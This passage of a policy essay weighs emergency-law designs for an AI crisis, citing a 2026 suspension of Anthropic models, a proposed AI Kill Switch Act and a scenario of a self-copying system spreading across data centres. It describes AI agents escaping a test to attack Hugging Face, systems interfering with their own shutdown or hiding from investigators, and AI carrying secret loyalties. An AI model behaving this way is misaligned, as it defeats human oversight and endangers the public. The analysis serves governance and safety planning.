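| State disaster laws | Many governors can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property | They apply in one state only |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing | It reaches the developer, not whoever is hosting an escaped copy |

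The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting a president seize computing capacity. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. The government could still require a cloud company to serve it first, but would have to pay. According to Lawfare, Congress designed the Act's compulsory powers for steel mills and tank factories, and how well they fit an AI company depends on what the government demands. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains that Congress had set most of these powers to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless it extended them.

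Legislators wrote many state disaster laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but often defined a disaster more broadly than federal law does, to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor may therefore have a clearer legal claim than the president to take over a data centre.

Other countries have begun to plan for an AI emergency more directly. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister order data centres to shut down in an "AI security or operational emergency". The text, which ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, calls these last-resort powers.

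### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models out of use without declaring an emergency. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or the related but stronger Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it possible to use the model to find and exploit software weaknesses. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users the same day.

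*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two legal grounds the department cited. The first lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm found the use of both unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. A customer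 with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

The government issued the order without publishing it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends such private letters to chip exporters, but had never sent one so broad. It also asks why the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

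Officials who wanted to act quickly claimed that an old power covered a new case instead of admitting that they were exceeding their powers, a pattern Gross would recognise. If a court accepted the claim, the next administration could use the same power. The order also lacked the safeguards of a well-drafted emergency law, since it needed no vote and the department alone decided when to lift it. Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic said it agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

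Trump nevertheless cited his administration's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that a strong president was enough. The suspension was fast and ended after 18 days. But it worked because one company controlled all access to the models and chose to comply. A president could not have used it against a system already running on other companies' computers.

### Rules proposed in advance

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is meant to give the government a clear power to order shutdowns. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after a serious incident. Such incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or killing ten people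 or causing $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

The bill gives companies better protection than it gives Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, though it must obey the order in the meantime. Congress receives a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it. Orders do not expire, and Congress does not vote on them.

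It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, whereas the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. The government could answer that the bill describes adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill also applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

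Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks discussing kill switches is premature, because AI systems do not yet take over computers and become impossible to shut down. He prefers mandatory monitoring. Monitoring and kill switches complement each other, since officials need to know what a system is doing to make a sensible decision to shut it down.

In an October article for the Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier proposed limits on state governors' emergency powers. A governor would need objective, verifiable findings before declaring an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would an AI company's internal warning that nobody else had examined. The declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. Each approval would have a fixed end date, and renewal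 would require a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

Frazier wants states to adopt these rules before they need them. During the pandemic, Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, and by then the question had become partisan.

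His proposals meet several of Rossiter's tests, but they let a simple majority renew an emergency as often as it likes. The need for a renewal vote restrains a governor much less in a state where one party holds both the governorship and the legislature. The requirement for independent findings could also be hard to meet quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July. An independent body would have had trouble identifying the system sooner without access to OpenAI's records.

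### A system that spreads

Suppose one Monday morning an AI system begins copying itself from its developer's servers to other companies' machines. By evening it is running in forty American data centres, which also serve banks, airlines and hospitals. Nobody has died, and the developer says it can remove the copies within days. Some outside experts believe the system will spread to millions of personal computers before then. Others think that criminals are running a stolen copy and that the danger is exaggerated. The president wants to shut down the forty data centres and seize computing capacity elsewhere to search for more copies.

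Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade a loss of control by how severe it is and how long it lasts. In the scenario, the experts mainly disagree about how long it would last. The disagreement matters because, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains, a system confined to data centres is fairly simple to shut down, whereas one that has spread to personal computers may be impossible to track down. If the pessimists are right, a day's delay could be very harmful.

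For the design inside the law, assume that Congress has passed a statute combining Ackerman's timetable with Frazier's rules. The president can act alone for a week, an independent technical body must confirm the danger within three days, and Congress then votes. The statute lets the president shut down data centres and requisition computing capacity in return for compensation, which Frazier would not allow. It cannot use Ackerman's trigger, an attack that has already killed many people, because the president would then have to wait for a disaster he might have prevented. For Gross's design, assume that Congress has passed no such statute. The president gives the orders anyway, admits that they are illegal and asks the public to judge him.

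### The first hours

Both designs let the president give the order on Monday evening. Under Gross's, nobody has to check whether the statute covers the case, but the order may take longer to carry out. The president needs a data centre's operators to switch it off, and their customers will sue if they do so without legal cause, as telephone customers did over surveillance after September 11. The operators' lawyers would hesitate far longer over an order that the president himself called illegal.

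Anthropic's behaviour in June supports this. It complied with the government's order the same day, although it disagreed with the order and the legal basis was doubtful. An order under a clear statute would presumably be obeyed at least as readily.

The statute's advantage disappears if the president needs a measure that Congress did not foresee. He might want software companies to send an update that deletes the system from people's computers without their permission. If the closed list of powers does not include this, he must ask Congress to add it or act illegally. A longer list would reduce this risk but give every later president more powers to misuse.

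Under either design, the president depends on what the developer tells him. The developer has the activity logs and knows best how the system behaves, but it also has reasons to play down the danger. Lieu's bill would give it 15 days to report an incident. Under Ackerman's timetable, Congress would vote on the emergency eight days before the report was due. An emergency statute would have to give the technical body the logs within hours, and the opposition would need to see them before the vote. Ackerman's proposal would give opposition members immediate access to the government's documents, but he did not have to consider evidence belonging to a private company.

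Gross's model works less well here. The president can disclose what he knew but not what the developer withheld, and without legal authority he may be unable to make the developer hand over the logs. The public would then have to judge his decision without the most important evidence.

### A false alarm

Suppose the technical body reports on Thursday that the pessimists were wrong and that most of the suspicious activity came from ordinary criminal software. Under the statute, the president loses his justification and must reopen the data centres. The independent finding therefore limits how long a false alarm lasts, but it does not stop the president from raising one. He is unlikely to suffer much for the mistake, since he acted lawfully, and this makes it easier to declare the next emergency on weak evidence.

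Under Gross's model, the fear of punishment should make the president more careful. That fear is weak in the United States, where the president has broad immunity and the pardon power, and it would not stop a president who was sure that millions of lives were at stake. He might not expect the public to condemn him, either. Frazier cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought it moderately or significantly likely.

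However, voters may judge a mistaken shutdown more strictly than they judged wartime detention, because closing forty data centres would stop payments, ground flights and disrupt hospitals for millions of voters. Politics should restrain a president better when the harm falls on the majority, as Posner and Vermeule would predict.

A successful shutdown creates the opposite problem. If it stops the system before anything terrible happens, the president's critics can say that nothing was ever going to happen. Gross relies on hindsight, so a president who was right may then be punished. Investigators could settle the question only by studying the system afterwards, so someone must preserve it. Lieu's bill would require a company that receives a shutdown order to keep the model's weights and activity records, and either design could adopt the same rule. But the bill would also exempt the information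 that companies give the government from freedom-of-information laws, leaving the public unable to check the official account.

### What nobody can undo

An operator can switch a data centre back on, but that doesn't undo the harm the shutdown caused, such as the death of a patient whose hospital lost its records. Deleting a model is also irreversible if no copy remains. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since the system may have spread beyond recovery by the time everyone agrees about the danger.

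A statute can set different rules for these actions in advance. It might let the president disconnect a data centre from the internet on his own authority, but require the technical body's finding before he turns it off and a judge's permission before he erases anything. Lieu's bill has a simpler version of this idea. It directs officials to consider steps such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version, and to weigh the danger to critical infrastructure.

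Approval after the event cannot restore anything the president destroyed, and at this scale it may not lead to compensation either. Captain Little's debt was large enough to worry him beforehand, but Congress could easily repay it. The losses from closing forty data centres could reach billions of dollars. If Congress refused to ratify the shutdown, no official could cover those losses, so the companies and their customers would bear them unless Congress paid anyway.

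The seizure of computing capacity would soon reach the courts. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power, but the government thought the procedure too slow. Truman told Congress that it could reverse his decision, and Congress did nothing. The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, because no statute authorised the seizure, and he returned the mills.

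His conduct was close to Gross's model, except that he claimed the Constitution gave him the power. The case shows that a court can order a president to stop a continuing illegal act before the public has reached any verdict, and he must then obey or defy the order. In the AI scenario, a judge might order the government to return the machines in the second week, while the search is still under way. A judge applying the statute would be more likely to ask whether the technical body had made its finding and the government had offered compensation.

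### From the second month to the eighth

An AI emergency has no endpoint as clear as a surrender or a ceasefire, because nobody can prove that the last copy of a computer program is gone. By the second month, investigators in the scenario find new copies only occasionally. By the fourth, they have found none for several weeks, and the experts disagree again, some saying that the system is gone and others that it has learned to hide.

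Under Ackerman's timetable, a Republican president backed by all 44 Republicans in the Senate that meets in January 2027 would need the following help.

| Vote | Votes needed in the Senate | Democrats needed |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first week | 51 | 7 |
| Second month | 60 | 16 |
| Fourth month | 70 | 26 |
| Sixth month | 80 | 36 |
| Eighth month | 80 | 36 |

The emergency would probably end at the fourth or sixth month unless someone found another copy. Ending it then is good for the forty data centres, whose owners could have replaced or cleaned the affected machines long before. It also stops the government from keeping the seized computers indefinitely. By the eighth month, agencies would have found other uses for them, as French police made emergency searches part of their routine.

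But the escalator assumes that the case for emergency powers weakens unless another attack occurs. A hidden AI system might become more dangerous without any visible sign, for instance by slowly acquiring money and computers. Twenty-one senators could then end the search while the danger was still growing. Ackerman's defenders can answer that Congress would have had months to pass an ordinary law, by the usual majority, that allowed long-term monitoring with narrower powers. Such a law is probably the right way to handle a danger that may last for years, although France's law of 2017 shows that ordinary legislation can make emergency measures permanent.

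The timing problem in Gross's model is worse here, because nobody knows when the crisis has ended. A president can postpone the public's verdict indefinitely by saying that the danger continues. The obvious remedy is a deadline, such as requiring the president to ask Congress for ratification within thirty days and again every two months while the seizure lasts. With those votes, the model would look much like an emergency statute, except that the president would still be breaking the law between votes.

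### Leaders who need fewer people

Every design for emergency power depends partly on people who can refuse an order, or carry it out half-heartedly as South Korea's soldiers did. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build such systems could give them secret loyalties that safety tests don't detect, and a small group could keep the strongest tools for planning, persuasion and hacking to itself.

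Davidson and his colleagues' argument is about AI systems more capable than people, and no government has yet used AI in this way. A president in 2026 would still need human soldiers to occupy a parliament and human engineers to run a data centre. But the scenario gives a president the means they worry about. Unlike a seized steel mill, which still only makes steel, seized computing capacity can run thousands of AI agents that write orders, monitor opponents and search private messages.

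Replacing officials with AI agents would weaken both designs, because both rely on subordinates. Ackerman's escalator ends with officials across the country choosing between the president and the courts, and software built to obey the president would not make that choice. Gross's design requires officials to fear punishment and to tell the public what they did. If AI agents do most of the work, fewer officials will have done anything they could be punished for or disclose.

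Davidson and his colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable ones, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. An emergency statute could also allow the government to use seized computers only to search for the escaped system, and require that inspectors chosen by the opposition be able to see what those computers are running.

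### Agents that obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a different safeguard in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve the people they work for only within the law. Developers would build them to refuse illegal orders, at least those that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A soldier may refuse such an order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent may have neither motive.

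Such agents would make the escalator much stronger. If a renewal got 79 votes instead of the required 80, an agent could check the result and stop using the emergency power, whatever the president announced. Agents would do less to limit a president acting under a vague statute, because where the law lets him do what he "considers" necessary, an agent that follows the law would generally carry it out.

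Much would also depend on whose reading of the law the agent followed. The Commerce Department had a legal argument for its order to Anthropic, and the Justice Department had one for its interrogation methods in 2002. An agent that accepted the government's legal advice would have carried out both. If the agent followed its own reading, its unelected developer would have considerable influence over what the government could do in an emergency.

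Under Gross's model, law-following agents would refuse to act illegally whether or not the act was justified. If the forty data centres relied on such agents to manage their machines, the president's illegal shutdown order might fail even if it were the only way to stop the system. Human operators could still cut the power by hand, though this would take longer when speed mattered most. Gross might welcome their involvement, because each operator would have to decide whether to break the law.

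Developers could instead include an override. A named official would state that her order was illegal, and the agent would obey and immediately publish her statement. This would get officials to make the open admission that they have rarely volunteered. But it would create an approved procedure for breaking the law, much like the torture warrants that Gross rejected.
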